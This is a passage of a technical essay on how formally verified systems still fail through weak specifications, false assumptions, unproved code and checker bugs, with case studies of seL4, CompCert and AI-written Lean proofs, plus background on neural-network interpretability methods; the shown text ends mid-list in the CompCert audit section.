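# Specification errors in verified systems and in formal claims about AI internals

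## What does a proof about a system establish, and where can it miss?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system behaves in a stated way. Unlike testing, which checks a program's output on chosen inputs, a proof covers every input. Researchers have verified an operating-system kernel (seL4), a C compiler (CompCert), file systems, cryptographic libraries and parts of processors.

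A verification starts from a description of the system, usually the program code or a mathematical model of a chip. The specification formally states the property the system should have and the assumptions under which it should hold. The proof shows that the system, as described, has that property under those assumptions. For most real programs the proof is far too long for people to check reliably, so engineers write it in a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks each step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step does not follow.

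Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, described how a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that, for every compression level and all data smaller than 1024 × 1024 × 1024 bytes, compressing the data and then decompressing it gives back the original. The size limit defines the theorem's domain, the set of inputs (or, in other cases, internal states) that the claim covers. Like any such theorem, this one establishes only what its formula states. It doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller than the original, so a pair of programs that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it, although the actual library also passed its test suite.

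A proof also depends on things that must be right but that nobody has proved, which engineers call the trusted computing base. It normally includes the proof checker, the hardware and the compiler that turns the code into machine instructions. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes, adds the operating system, the way engineers run the verification tools, and the specification. The specification is easy to overlook. Engineers can prove that a program meets its specification, but they have no further document to prove the specification against, only what people had in mind.

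### A sorting program and its specifications

Suppose a programmer wants to sort a list of whole numbers. Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, in *IronSpec*, use this case to show how a reasonable-looking specification goes wrong. The first thing most people would write is that the output is in ascending order:

for every position *i* with 0 ≤ *i* < |out| − 1, out[*i*] ≤ out[*i* + 1]

Here |out| is the length of the output. A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list can be proved to meet this specification, because an empty list has no elements that could be out of order. The specification also allows a program to return [1, 42, 100] for the input [1, 6, 7, 2].

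The formula never mentions the input. A second clause fixes this by requiring the output to contain the same items as the input (multiset(input) = multiset(output)). A multiset is an unordered collection in which repeats count. If the clause compared ordinary sets instead, a program could turn [2, 2, 1] into [1, 2] and still pass.

A hasty programmer might instead write that the output equals the input. This is too strong, because no program can satisfy both it and the first clause unless the input is already sorted. Goldweber and colleagues call a specification too weak if it admits even one implementation with unwanted behaviour, and too strong if it rules out some behaviour people want.

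Someone who tries to prove a correct sorting program against the too-strong specification will fail and look for the reason. They may check the code or the proof first, but they will know that something is wrong. With the too-weak specification, the proof succeeds and gives no sign of the error, so the specification errors that survive in finished, verified systems should mostly be of the weak kind.

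An extreme case of weakness is the vacuous property, which holds for a trivial reason, such as a condition that never occurs. "If the input has fewer than zero items, the output is in ascending order" is true of every program, because no list has fewer than zero items and, in logic, "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false. Vacuous properties can arise by accident in a long specification, which may contain dozens of conditions. If two of them contradict each other, no input meets them all, and every property that depends on them is vacuously true. Goldweber and colleagues report that in January 2022 Notional Finance found a double-spending vulnerability in a verified smart contract, a program that handles funds on a blockchain, after the contract was already in use. Part of the specification was vacuous, so the proof would pass even with a faulty implementation, and people who inspected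 the specification by hand had missed the problem.

A proof that a program meets its specification does not show that the specification captures what the programmer intended. De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) opened their critique of program verification with the logician J. Barkley Rosser's question of how anyone could show that a precise definition matches a vague intuition. Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) gave the problem its best-known form. Smith imagined a program that splits a number C into factors A and B, with the specification A × B = C. The programmer proves it correct, tries it on 14, and gets 1 and 14. Forbidding 1 does not fix the specification, because −1 and −14 still satisfy it. Smith concluded that a proof of correctness shows only that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, are compatible, and proposed calling this "relative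 consistency".

Smith's second worry was that even a carefully written specification can omit something its designers failed to consider. In October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. The designers had not accounted for the moon, so a specification based on their model of the world would have omitted it too, and a flawless proof that the system met that specification would not have prevented the false alarm.

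### From the machine to the world

In the 1990s Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, worked out a schema that gives this second gap a definite place. As Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, sets it out, a requirement R is a condition that people want to hold in the world. A specification S is a condition on what happens at the boundary between the machine and the world, where the machine can act. Facts about the environment, E, hold whatever the machine does. The three must stand in this relation:

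E, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows by deduction from E and S, with no further knowledge of the world. (S in this formula is only the property. A specification in the fuller sense given above also includes the assumptions.)

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, carried the derivation through for the turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying. Let Enter, Push and Coin stand for the number of entries, pushes on the barrier and coins inserted so far. The requirement is then

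Enter ≤ Coin

The control software cannot act on this directly. It receives no signal when a visitor enters, and it cannot make anyone insert a coin. All it can do is lock and unlock the barrier. Two facts about the turnstile make that enough. A visitor has to push the barrier to a halfway position before entering, and the next visitor cannot push until the first has gone through, so Enter ≤ Push at all times. And nobody can push a locked barrier. If the software keeps Push ≤ Coin, then

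Enter ≤ Push ≤ Coin

and the requirement follows. To keep Push ≤ Coin, the software must have the barrier locked before the next push whenever the two counts are equal. A third fact fixes the deadline: the hydraulic damping leaves at least 760 milliseconds between one push and the next, so the lock has to close within that time.

Every step of this argument depends on the physical barrier as well as the code. If a visitor climbs over the barrier, the software has met its specification but the zoo has still lost its fee. As with the empty list, there is also a trivial solution: a controller that never unlocks the barrier satisfies Enter ≤ Coin because Enter stays at zero. Jackson and Zave rule this out with a second requirement, that anyone who has paid can enter.

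A proof assistant can check that R follows from E and S if all three are written formally, but it cannot check that E is true. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, distinguish proving things about a model, which is mathematics, from proving that the model is correct, which is empirical. Most verification projects formalise only the machine's side, and engineers argue the rest in prose. A bridge premise is an unproved statement that links a proved property to the claim people care about, such as "Visitors can get in only through the turnstile".

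### Four kinds of error

With the schema in place, the ways a verified system can disappoint people fall into four kinds.

- A *specification error* means that the stated property is not what people intended. It is too weak, too strong, vacuous or about the wrong thing. The permanently locked turnstile gets through because of one.
- An *assumption error* means that something the proof takes for granted about the hardware, the compiler, unverified code, users or inputs is false. The visitor who climbs the barrier exposes one.
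- An *implementation error* means that the system fails to do what its specification requires, as when the turnstile software counts a single coin twice. A sound proof excludes this for the code it covers, as long as the assumptions hold, so in verified systems such errors sit mainly in the code around the proved part.
- A *proof-checker error* means that the checker accepted an argument that is not a proof.

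Hillel Wayne's newsletter piece *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (Computer Things, 2025) describes a clear specification error. Wayne collects verified versions of a small function that pads text on the left to a given width. A critic had found that most of them, perhaps all, misbehave on some inputs. Given a Hebrew letter with several vowel and accent marks, the Lean version adds too few dashes as padding. The theorem is that the length of the output equals the larger of the requested width and the length of the input, but each mark adds to that length without taking up room on the screen. People wanted text that fills a given width on the screen. Wayne points out that this property is very hard to express formally, since it depends on fonts and on an official description of Unicode that runs to 1,243 pages.

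The standard example of an assumption error is the landing of Lufthansa flight 2904 at Warsaw in 1993. Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020) give a simplified version for teaching. The requirement is that the pilot can engage reverse thrust, which slows the aircraft, exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. The specification is that reverse thrust is available exactly when the sensors detect pulses from the wheels. Two assumptions connect them: the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway, and the sensors give pulses exactly when the wheels turn. The first assumption is false when an aircraft skims on a film of water on a wet runway with its wheels barely turning. Van Lamsweerde writes in *From Worlds to Machines* only that the incident "might have resulted" from this assumption. The teaching version is too simple to be a full account of the accident, but it shows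 how software can satisfy its specification while the aircraft runs off the end of the runway.

The Warsaw error could also be placed in the first category, because the specification described wheel pulses instead of motion. Binary search, a method for finding an item in a sorted list, presents Wayne with the same difficulty. Programmers had argued informally that their code was correct for integers of unlimited size, then ran it on machines where a large enough sum overflows. Wayne classifies this as a wrong property but concedes that it could equally be a wrong assumption. A workable test is to ask whether the system would have done what people wanted if every assumption had been true. Binary search would have worked with unlimited integers and the braking logic would have worked with turning wheels, so both are assumption errors. The padding function would still have printed too few dashes,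 so its error is not an assumption error. However, the test requires a list of the assumptions, and the ones that cause trouble are often those that nobody wrote down.

Proof-checker errors, which long seemed the least pressing of the four, became harder to dismiss in 2026. In October 2025, Wayne wrote that they were much rarer than every other way verified code goes wrong, and included them only for completeness. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents have become very effective at finding vulnerabilities in software, including Lean's own checker, and links to two postmortems on soundness bugs from August 2026. A soundness bug is a fault that lets a checker accept a false theorem.

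Lean's developers responded by including four additional checkers with the system, and users can run their proofs through all of them. For one of these, con-leche, the AI model Claude wrote both the code and a proof of consistency, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. Con-leche still depends on the compiler and runtime that build it. Breitner therefore had AI translate it into Rust, then proved that the translation is a refinement of the original algorithm, meaning that the algorithm allows every behaviour of the translation. Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to share a bug, so a proof that passes both versions of the checker is well protected against a bug in either compiler. This leaves users with less to trust, but the consistency proof still assumes that a version of set theory is consistent and relies on the official Lean checker to verify it.

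Extra checkers don't help when the theorem is the wrong one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, around 45% of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The post, from a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, looked at 290 theorems with such code and found around 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4, an impressive but smaller result. OpenAI had never claimed that the files covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have assumed they did, and would have been wrong in roughly one case in eight.

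### The parts of a neural network

To prove something about the inside of a neural network, we first need names for its parts. A network turns an input into an output through many arithmetic steps arranged in layers, and the intermediate numbers are called activations. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each word or word-piece of the text has its own list of activations, often thousands of numbers long. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers between them process each position separately.

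Single activations are mostly hard to interpret, so researchers look instead for features, which are directions or units in the activations that they read as standing for concepts. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives past tense, character names and sentiment as examples. If *x* is the list of activations at some position and *v* is a feature's direction, the dot product *v* · *x* measures how strongly the feature is present. The values of *v* and *x* are facts about the network, but the label "past tense" is people's interpretation of them.

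A circuit is a part of the network's computation graph that researchers say produces a given behaviour. The graph's points are the network's components, and its arrows show how numbers flow between them. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits at first connected features, later work connected whole components such as attention heads, and recent work has begun to return to features.

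Researchers test what a component contributes by patching, which means replacing some of the network's internal activations with other values. The usual experiment takes three runs. In the first, the network completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the researcher stores the activations. In the second, it completes the same sentence about the Colosseum. The third run repeats the second, except that the researcher swaps in the stored activations at one place. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that place carries information that can affect the answer. Ablation is a cruder variant that sets the activations to zero or to an average.

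Patching gives causal evidence, but only for the inputs the researcher tried, and even there it can mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a counterexample that Makelov and colleagues published in 2024. They patched along a direction that combined a part that tracked the concept but had no connection to the output with a part that could affect the output but was normally inactive. The patch used the signal from the first part to activate the second, which changed the answer by a route the network had not been using.

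Features are also hard to find, because a network can pack many more of them into its activations than it has numbers to hold them, at the price of some interference. A single unit may then respond to several unrelated things. The common remedy is to train a second, more readable network. A sparse autoencoder takes the activations *x* at one place, converts them into a much longer list *z* in which only a few entries differ from zero, and rebuilds an approximation of *x* from that list:

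*z* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*),  *x̂* = *Vz* + *c*

Training adjusts *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* to bring *x̂* close to *x*. The function *f*, often together with a penalty, keeps most entries of *z* at zero. Each entry of *z* is a candidate feature, and the matching column of *V* is its direction.

A transcoder has the same form as an autoencoder, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. It therefore imitates a step of the model's computation, while an autoencoder only redescribes the model's state. The transcoders that *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used on the Qwen-3 language models have 163,840 candidate features each. Autoencoders and transcoders are both replacement networks, which researchers train to stand in for part of a model in a more readable form. The faithfulness of a replacement network, a circuit or an explanation is how closely it matches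 what the model computes. Similar outputs do not guarantee faithfulness. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a transcoder may predict a layer well through shortcuts or memorised patterns of its own, and that an explanation built on it may then fail on unfamiliar data.

The claim "On every prompt of this form, the past-tense feature is active only when the verb is in the past tense" thus has a property, a domain and assumptions, just like the claim about the sorting program. One of its assumptions is that the feature is correctly labeled.

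## What has gone wrong in the verified kernel seL4?

An operating system's kernel has full control of the hardware, so a bug in it can damage everything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which provides only the basic mechanisms for memory, scheduling and messages and leaves the rest, including device drivers, to ordinary programs. Researchers at NICTA, an Australian research institute, and the University of New South Wales completed a proof of its C code in July 2009. People have tested and used the kernel for more than fifteen years since then, so its record shows what sort of error gets past a proof.

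### The layers of the proof

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes the kernel at four levels of detail. The abstract specification describes what each system call (a program's request to the kernel) does, but not how the kernel does it. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The third level is the C code, which programmers wrote by hand to make the kernel fast, and the fourth is the binary compiled from it.

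The top level of seL4's specification can leave out a great deal. *8,700 LoC 1 Microkernel 0 Bugs* (Heiser, 2009) shows the abstract specification of the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides what runs next. In a few lines, it allows the scheduler to pick any active thread (a running strand of a program) or else the idle thread. A kernel that always picked the idle thread, and so never ran a program, would satisfy it. The actual scheduling rule appears only one level down.

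Refinement proofs connect the levels. If A, E and C stand for the abstract specification, the executable specification and the C code, the two main theorems are that E refines A and that C refines E, and it follows that C refines A. To prove that C refines E, say, the researchers define a relation R between the states of the two systems and show that a single step never breaks it:

if R(σ, s) holds and C can move from s to s′, then E can move from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds

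Applied repeatedly, this covers runs of any length. The model lets user programs do anything with the memory they can reach, so the theorem also covers malicious programs.

Most of Klein and colleagues' work went into proving more than 150 invariants, facts that are true before and after every kernel step. One of the simpler ones is that if anyone holds the right to reply to a thread, that thread is waiting for a reply. Writing, documenting and testing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the correctness proof took about 20, of which 9 went into tools and frameworks. Because of the proof, the researchers know that the kernel never crashes, never enters an infinite loop and never follows a null pointer "as long as our assumptions hold".

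The last layer of proof, from C to binary, removes the large assumption that the compiler translates the C code correctly. Compilers have bugs, and as Heiser (2026) points out, a compiler may also interpret ambiguous parts of the C language differently from the people who wrote the proof. The seL4 researchers first tried the verified compiler CompCert, and the kernel crashed. Their linker scripts, which control how the compiled pieces fit together, relied on behavior of the common compiler GCC that the C standard does not guarantee, but this was easy to fix. A deeper problem was that a kernel deliberately breaks the C standard, for instance by converting integers into memory addresses, and the researchers read CompCert's theorem as covering only programs that obey the standard.

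They therefore directly checked the binary that GCC produces. A tool translates each machine-code function into logic, using a model of the ARM instruction set that researchers had tested extensively against real chips. Automatic solvers then try to prove that the function refines its C counterpart. By 2014 this worked at a modest level of compiler optimisation for all the originally verified functions except those that operate the hardware directly. At the higher level normally used to build the kernel, it worked for 214 of 266 functions, so for a while most users ran a binary without the full proof.

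### Proving that the specification is worth meeting

If the abstract specification contains a mistake, a binary proved to refine it will contain the same mistake. Klein and colleagues acknowledge this and respond by proving further theorems about the specification that are closer to what users want. For seL4, these theorems concern security.

The person who sets up a system writes a policy p, which sorts threads and memory into labelled groups and lists what each group may do to the others. A kernel state s conforms to the policy, written pas_refined(p, s), when no group holds more authority in s than p gives it. Suppose s conforms and the kernel, acting for some thread, moves from s to s′. The integrity theorem is that every difference between s and s′ is a change p allows that thread to make. A companion theorem, authority confinement, is that pas_refined(p, s′) still holds, so the same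 reasoning applies to each later step.

These two proofs took only 7.4 person-months, because the researchers could work on the abstract specification and use refinement to extend the results to the code. The theorems are also much easier to compare with what people want than a description of every system call. They apply only if the policy does not let one group grant authority to another and the thread the kernel is acting for does not have full control over a separate group. If an engineer gives two programs that are meant to be isolated write access to each other's memory, the theorems remain true but the programs are not isolated. For some configurations, a verified program sets the system up to match a written description, which removes mistakes in carrying out the description, but the description itself can still be wrong.

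Attempting a stronger theorem can also expose a weakness in the model. The first proof assumed that a running program could change any memory accessible to user programs. This was enough to prove the kernel correct, since it only made the kernel's task harder. It was not precise enough to prove that information does not pass between programs, so the researchers had to specify precisely which memory each program can reach while it runs.

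### What the proofs take for granted

*What the Proofs Assume*, published by the seL4 Foundation, which now maintains the kernel, describes the trusted computing base. This includes about 340 lines of handwritten ARM assembly, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, and about 1,200 lines of boot code that bring the machine into its starting state. The proofs also assume that the hardware behaves as modelled and that the kernel correctly manages the caches and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). Caches are small, fast memories that hold copies of recently used data, and the TLB holds recently used entries from the table that translates a program's memory addresses into physical ones.

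Some devices, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor. A faulty or hostile device could use this direct memory access (DMA) to overwrite the kernel. The proofs assume that such devices are absent or behave properly, so anyone who wants the theorems to hold on a machine with a DMA device must also verify that device's driver.

The proof is less rigorous about the kernel's own memory accesses than about the rest. The researchers assume that memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs, and they prove conditions that should guarantee this. But the proof does not ensure that the list of conditions is complete, and the Foundation says that users have to trust the researchers to have found them all.

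Klein and colleagues describe an incident that shows how a false assumption in a proof can make necessary code look safe to delete. In the formal model, an interrupt that the kernel has masked (switched off) never arrives, so code to handle one would never run, and a tidy programmer would delete it. On one development board, however, such interrupts arrived frequently. The remedy was to add the fault to the hardware model, which someone could do only after noticing it on a real board.

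### The errors found during development

The project's bug counts come from two accounts that look inconsistent at first, one by Klein and colleagues and a simpler breakdown in Heiser's 2009 slides. Klein and colleagues report that the first refinement proof, between the two specifications, led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of these changes were related to bugs in the algorithms or the design, and the rest made the proof easier. Testing and use had already revealed 16 defects in the C code before the C proof began, and the proof revealed another 144.

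| Where the errors were | Klein and colleagues | Heiser |
|---|---|---|
| C code | 16 from testing and use, 144 from the proof | 160 |
| Executable specification (design) | about 200 changes | about 150 bugs |
| Abstract specification | about 300 changes | about 150 bugs |

The two accounts agree on the C code if Heiser's 160 bugs include the 16 found in testing, since 16 and 144 make 160. The slide lists the 160 under "during verification" and the 16 separately under testing, but its grand total of 460 doesn't include another 16, so the 160 most likely includes them. The other rows differ because Klein and colleagues counted changes and Heiser counted bugs. Half of the 300 changes to the abstract specification is 150, which matches Heiser's figure. Half of 200 would give 100 design bugs where Heiser has 150, but "about half" describes the two sets of changes together, and all these numbers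 are rounded.

According to Heiser's figures, about a third of the errors were in the abstract specification, the standard for judging everything else. The proof could reveal them because a refinement proof fails wherever two levels are inconsistent, whichever one is wrong. It can't reveal a misunderstanding that caused the same error in both levels, and the same project had written both.

The errors in the C code were mostly shallow. Programmers had mistyped something, misread the executable specification or failed to update every place a change affected. That makes sense, since the first proof had already dealt with flawed algorithms. Many of these errors could still have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole, and testing had found only one in ten.

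### The record since 2009

According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in verified code since that proof was finished, or an integrity defect since the integrity proofs were finished. In the same period, people found defects in unverified configurations of the kernel and small defects in every unproved part of verified configurations: hardware assumptions, compiler assumptions and boot code.

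That claim is impressive, but it covers only implementation errors in verified code. If the code faithfully implements a bad specification, the error does not count as a functional correctness defect. Partly for this reason, the Foundation keeps tests for verified code, to confirm that the kernel does what its developers intended as well as what they specified. A verified configuration is a build of the kernel, for a particular processor and set of features, to which the proofs apply. Every such build also contains some code that nobody has proved correct.

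The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (November 2025) reports a bug that may have been a specification error. On 64-bit Arm processors, the kernel could undo a change that a program managing a virtual machine had made to the virtual machine's timer registers. The release notes credit the discovery to two people, one working on the integrity proofs and the other independently. Integrity proofs for seL4 work on the abstract specification and build on the proof of functional correctness. If functional correctness had already been proved for this code, then the specification allowed the unwanted behaviour, and the attempt to prove a stronger property exposed it. The release notes do not state whether it had been.

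The critical bug in that release was more ordinary. It affected x86 processors with virtualisation switched on, a configuration without proofs. The kernel kept faulty records of the objects that represent virtual processors, so a program with the right permissions could crash the whole system. The bug had been there since version 4.0.0. Release 15.0.0, in March 2026, mostly added features.

Release 16.0.0, on 22 July 2026, is the most instructive, because two of its three security fixes affected verified configurations. The more serious one concerned 32-bit Arm. In seL4 a program needs a capability, an unforgeable token of permission, for each piece of memory it uses. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a sequence that goes wrong:

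1. A program maps a page of memory, so that an address leads to it.
2. It removes the page table, the part of the translation table that made the address work. The program still holds its capability for the page, which is now out of date.
3. It uses that capability to ask the kernel to clean the cache for the page.
4. The kernel does not check whether the page is still mapped. It issues the cache instruction for an address that leads nowhere, the processor raises a fault inside the kernel, and the system crashes.

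Every earlier version had this bug. Systems built with the project's two standard frameworks do not give their components the capabilities needed to trigger it. However, a program with the right to create kernel objects from free memory could set up a thread with those capabilities.

The missing check did not falsify the seventeen-year-old theorem that the kernel never crashes, because the proofs assume that cache operations have no effect on the kernel's behaviour. Klein and colleagues had said that this assumption holds only if the kernel implements and uses those operations correctly. Here the instruction was fine, but the kernel used it wrongly. Had the assumption been true, the missing check would have done no harm, so this is an assumption error. However, an assumption about "cache operations" sounds like an assumption about the processor, and a reviewer who looked only at the processor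 or the assembly code would have found nothing wrong.

The second fix concerned PAR_EL1, a register that Arm processors use to hold the result of an address translation. When the kernel switches from one thread to another, it must save the first thread's registers and restore the second's. In hypervisor mode, which supports virtual machines, it did not do this correctly for PAR_EL1. A thread running at the privilege level of a guest operating system could, with exact timing, overwrite the value that another such thread was about to read. The Foundation rated this a medium-severity breach of integrity. The bug was present in verified configurations because the proofs assume that context switching works.

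The third bug was the worst, and it affected only unverified x86-64 configurations. A malicious virtual machine and the program managing it could make the kernel jump to an arbitrary address and run their code with full privileges.

For release 17.0.0, later in 2026, the developers fixed more problems in unverified configurations and audited the unproved code inside verified ones. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues. The announcement does not list the defects or the configurations they affected, so readers cannot tell from it whether any of them could harm a verified configuration. According to the announcement, the audit improved parts of the kernel that the proofs do not cover, and it reports no failure of proved code. This is better evidence that the proved code is sound than another year without bug reports would have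 been, because people were looking for bugs, but it is still the project's own account.

### Secrets that leak through time

The known gap in the confidentiality theorem is of a different sort, because the researchers could describe it before anyone exploited it. Confidentiality means that a program cannot learn what it has no right to read. Nobody can see from a single run whether a program X has learned something about a program Y, since X's memory may change for all sorts of reasons. Klein and colleagues therefore compare two runs that differ only in Y's secrets. Write s ≈ t when two states look identical to X. In simplified form, the property is:

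if s ≈ t, and the system moves from s to s′ and from t to t′, then s′ ≈ t′

Noninterference means that one part of a system sees the same thing whatever another part's secrets are, and so learns nothing about them. In seL4 it holds between security domains, which are groups of threads that the kernel runs in fixed turns, but not between arbitrary threads.

The state in the theorem includes memory and registers, but not how long an operation takes. Suppose X fills a shared cache with its own data and then waits while Y runs. Y's memory accesses push some of X's data out. When X reads its data back, the missing pieces take longer to arrive, and X can work out from the delays which parts of the cache Y used. If Y was encrypting something, that pattern may depend on the secret key. The two runs end in states that look the same to X in the model, but X could tell them apart with a clock. Spectre,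 a family of processor attacks published in 2018, extracts stolen data through channels of this kind.

The theorem requires that the hardware model include every relevant channel, but the Foundation says, "We know this not to be the case." The proof covers channels through the kernel's stored data but not timing channels. The same limit applies to the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm that the company Proofcraft completed in 2026. A separate analysis of seL4 puts an upper bound on how long each system call can take. This helps engineers who must meet deadlines, but it doesn't rule out timing leaks, because a delay can vary with a secret and stay under the bound.

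In 2019 Qian Ge, Yuval Yarom, Tom Chothia and Gernot Heiser proposed a remedy called time protection and built it into an experimental version of seL4. Time protection divides the shared caches among domains and gives each domain its own copy of the kernel, because even the kernel's code leaves traces in a cache. Some state inside a processor core cannot be divided, so the kernel clears it at every switch between domains. Clearing more state takes longer, and that difference in time would itself leak information, so the kernel waits until a fixed time has passed before it starts the next domain.

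This works only if the processor offers a way to divide or clear every piece of state that affects timing, and Ge and colleagues found that some processors did not. In 2023, Robert Sison and colleagues expressed time protection as a formal property and proved it for a generic model of an operating system, but more work is needed to prove it for seL4's code. Such a proof would replace an assumption known to be false with the assumption that the processor can divide or clear this state, which chip designers could make true.

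## What has gone wrong in verified compilers?

The seL4 researchers guarded against compiler bugs by checking the binary that GCC produced for their kernel. Each new build needs its own check. Xavier Leroy and colleagues instead proved a compiler correct, so one proof covers every program it compiles. Their compiler, CompCert, first released in 2008, translates C into assembly language, the readable form of a processor's instructions.

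### What CompCert's theorem covers

The CompCert manual puts the theorem in words. For every source program S and every piece of assembly code T:

if the compiler turns S into T without reporting an error, then the observable behaviour of T improves on one of the allowed observable behaviours of S

Observable behaviour means the program's input and output, its accesses to "volatile" variables (which a device may read or change), and whether and how it ends. It excludes running time and memory use. S may have several allowed behaviours because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments. The word "improves" allows for undefined behaviour. Some mistakes, such as reading past the end of an array, leave a C program with no defined meaning, and from that point on the theorem guarantees nothing about T.

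A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy this theorem, just as a sorting function that always returned an empty list would satisfy the naive specification of sorting. This weakness does no harm because users would notice such a compiler at once.

To state the theorem, the developers had to define mathematically what each C program and each assembly program does. These two definitions are the specification. They restate parts of the C standard and the processor manuals, which are written in English, so a mistake in either definition is a specification error. This includes mistakes about the processor, because in a compiler proof the assembly definition determines what correct code is, although one could also call them false assumptions about hardware.

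The theorem also covers only the middle of the compiler. S is a syntax tree, a structured form of the program that the compiler builds from the text, and T is a similar tree for the assembly code. The compiler turns S into T in 15 passes, which include all the optimisations, and each pass has its own proof. Preprocessing, parsing and elaboration, which works out types and simplifies the program, happen before these passes. Of these three stages, only the parser has a proof. After the 15 passes, unproved code prints the assembly as text, and outside tools assemble and link it. The developers estimate that their proofs cover about 90% of the compiler's algorithms.

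### Six CPU-years of random programs

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert in the same way as ten other compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each end by printing a checksum of their variables. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If one checksum differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong. This works only if the program has a single correct meaning, so Csmith must avoid the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 C standard, and its programs' results must not depend on 52 other points that the standard leaves open.

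In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, 202 of them in LLVM and 79 in GCC. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another, and CompCert was no exception. The first wrong result came from a function that returns the value of this comparison:

−1 <= (1 && x)

CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC processors miscompiled a function that compares −1 with a value that is either 0 or 1. The comparison is always true, so the function should return 1, but the compiled code returned 0 because it treated −1 as an unsigned number, which made it the largest unsigned 32-bit integer. This bug and five like it were implementation errors in the unproved front end. Anyone relying on CompCert's correctness theorem has to assume that the front end passes on the right program, and these bugs made that assumption false. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer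 moved C's implicit number conversions into the proved part.

Two more bugs came from the model of PowerPC assembly. When a function needed a lot of memory for its local variables, CompCert could emit an instruction with an offset of −44,432, although the instruction has only 16 bits for the offset and the lowest value they can hold is −32,768. The model left out this limit because the developers expected the assembler to catch out-of-range numbers. It did, so compilation failed and nobody got a wrong program. But the model still gave a meaning to an instruction that does not exist, so this is a specification error of the weak kind.

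Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, the part that optimises the program, although they found middle-end bugs in every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith had found no wrong-code errors, after about six CPU-years of testing. They had designed Csmith mainly to find middle-end bugs, so this is strong evidence that the proof prevented bugs there, but weaker evidence about the rest of the compiler. At the time, Csmith's test programs did not include floating-point arithmetic, strings, unions, recursion or function pointers.

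### The audit of 2022

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines the compiler's unproved parts and assumptions one by one. It covers the official releases and two forks, including CompCert-KVX, which adds support for a processor made by Kalray.

Monniaux and Boulmé began with Coq, the proof assistant (since renamed Rocq). People have found about one critical bug a year in it, including one that let users prove a falsehood by using a data type with more than 255 cases. The two researchers were not very worried. For such a bug to harm CompCert by accident, a developer would have to trigger it unknowingly and so prove correct an optimisation that was wrong only in cases too rare for testing to find. They assumed that nobody was trying to fool the checker.

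CompCert runs outside Coq, after a tool called the extractor removes the proofs and translates the rest into the programming language OCaml. The extractor sometimes inserts casts that switch off OCaml's type checks. CompCert may be the only major project that uses the extractor, so the tool has had little testing elsewhere, but Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no extractor bug that could make CompCert produce wrong code.

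Axioms carry a subtler risk. For speed, CompCert's developers wrote some components in OCaml, such as the one that decides which variables to keep in the processor's registers, and used axioms to declare them to Coq as mathematical functions. But an OCaml function can return different outputs for the same input, which a mathematical function never does. Monniaux and Boulmé wrote a small example with a function that counts how often it has run. One can prove in Coq that two calls to it return equal numbers, but the numbers differ when the extracted program runs. Monniaux and Boulmé found no case where this had caused a bug in CompCert, which uses such components mostly for suggestions that proved code can check.

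They did find errors in the front end. In one case, a program has a global array t of three bytes. Inside a function, it declares a new t of four bytes and then, on the same line, an array s of the same size as t. Under the C standard, s should have four bytes, but CompCert gave it three because elaboration looked up the wrong t. Even if the front end had no errors, the model of C would still be open to dispute, as it was when the seL4 researchers considered using CompCert.

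CompCert's model also includes malloc, the standard routine that gives a program more memory on request. In the model, malloc always succeeds, but a real machine can run out of memory. In principle, a proved optimisation could therefore delete a programmer's check for failure as unnecessary. Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no optimisation that does so.

Most of the bugs turned up at the other end of the compiler. The proved passes produce a list of instructions, some of which are pseudo-instructions, shorthand for a longer sequence such as "copy this block of memory". Unproved OCaml code expands the shorthand and prints the result. Three of the errors there and in the assembly models differ in instructive ways:

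- On four processor families, the code that expanded the memory-copy instruction wrongly tested whether two of its operands shared a register. The program compiled, assembled and linked without complaint, and copied memory incorrectly. This was an implementation error.
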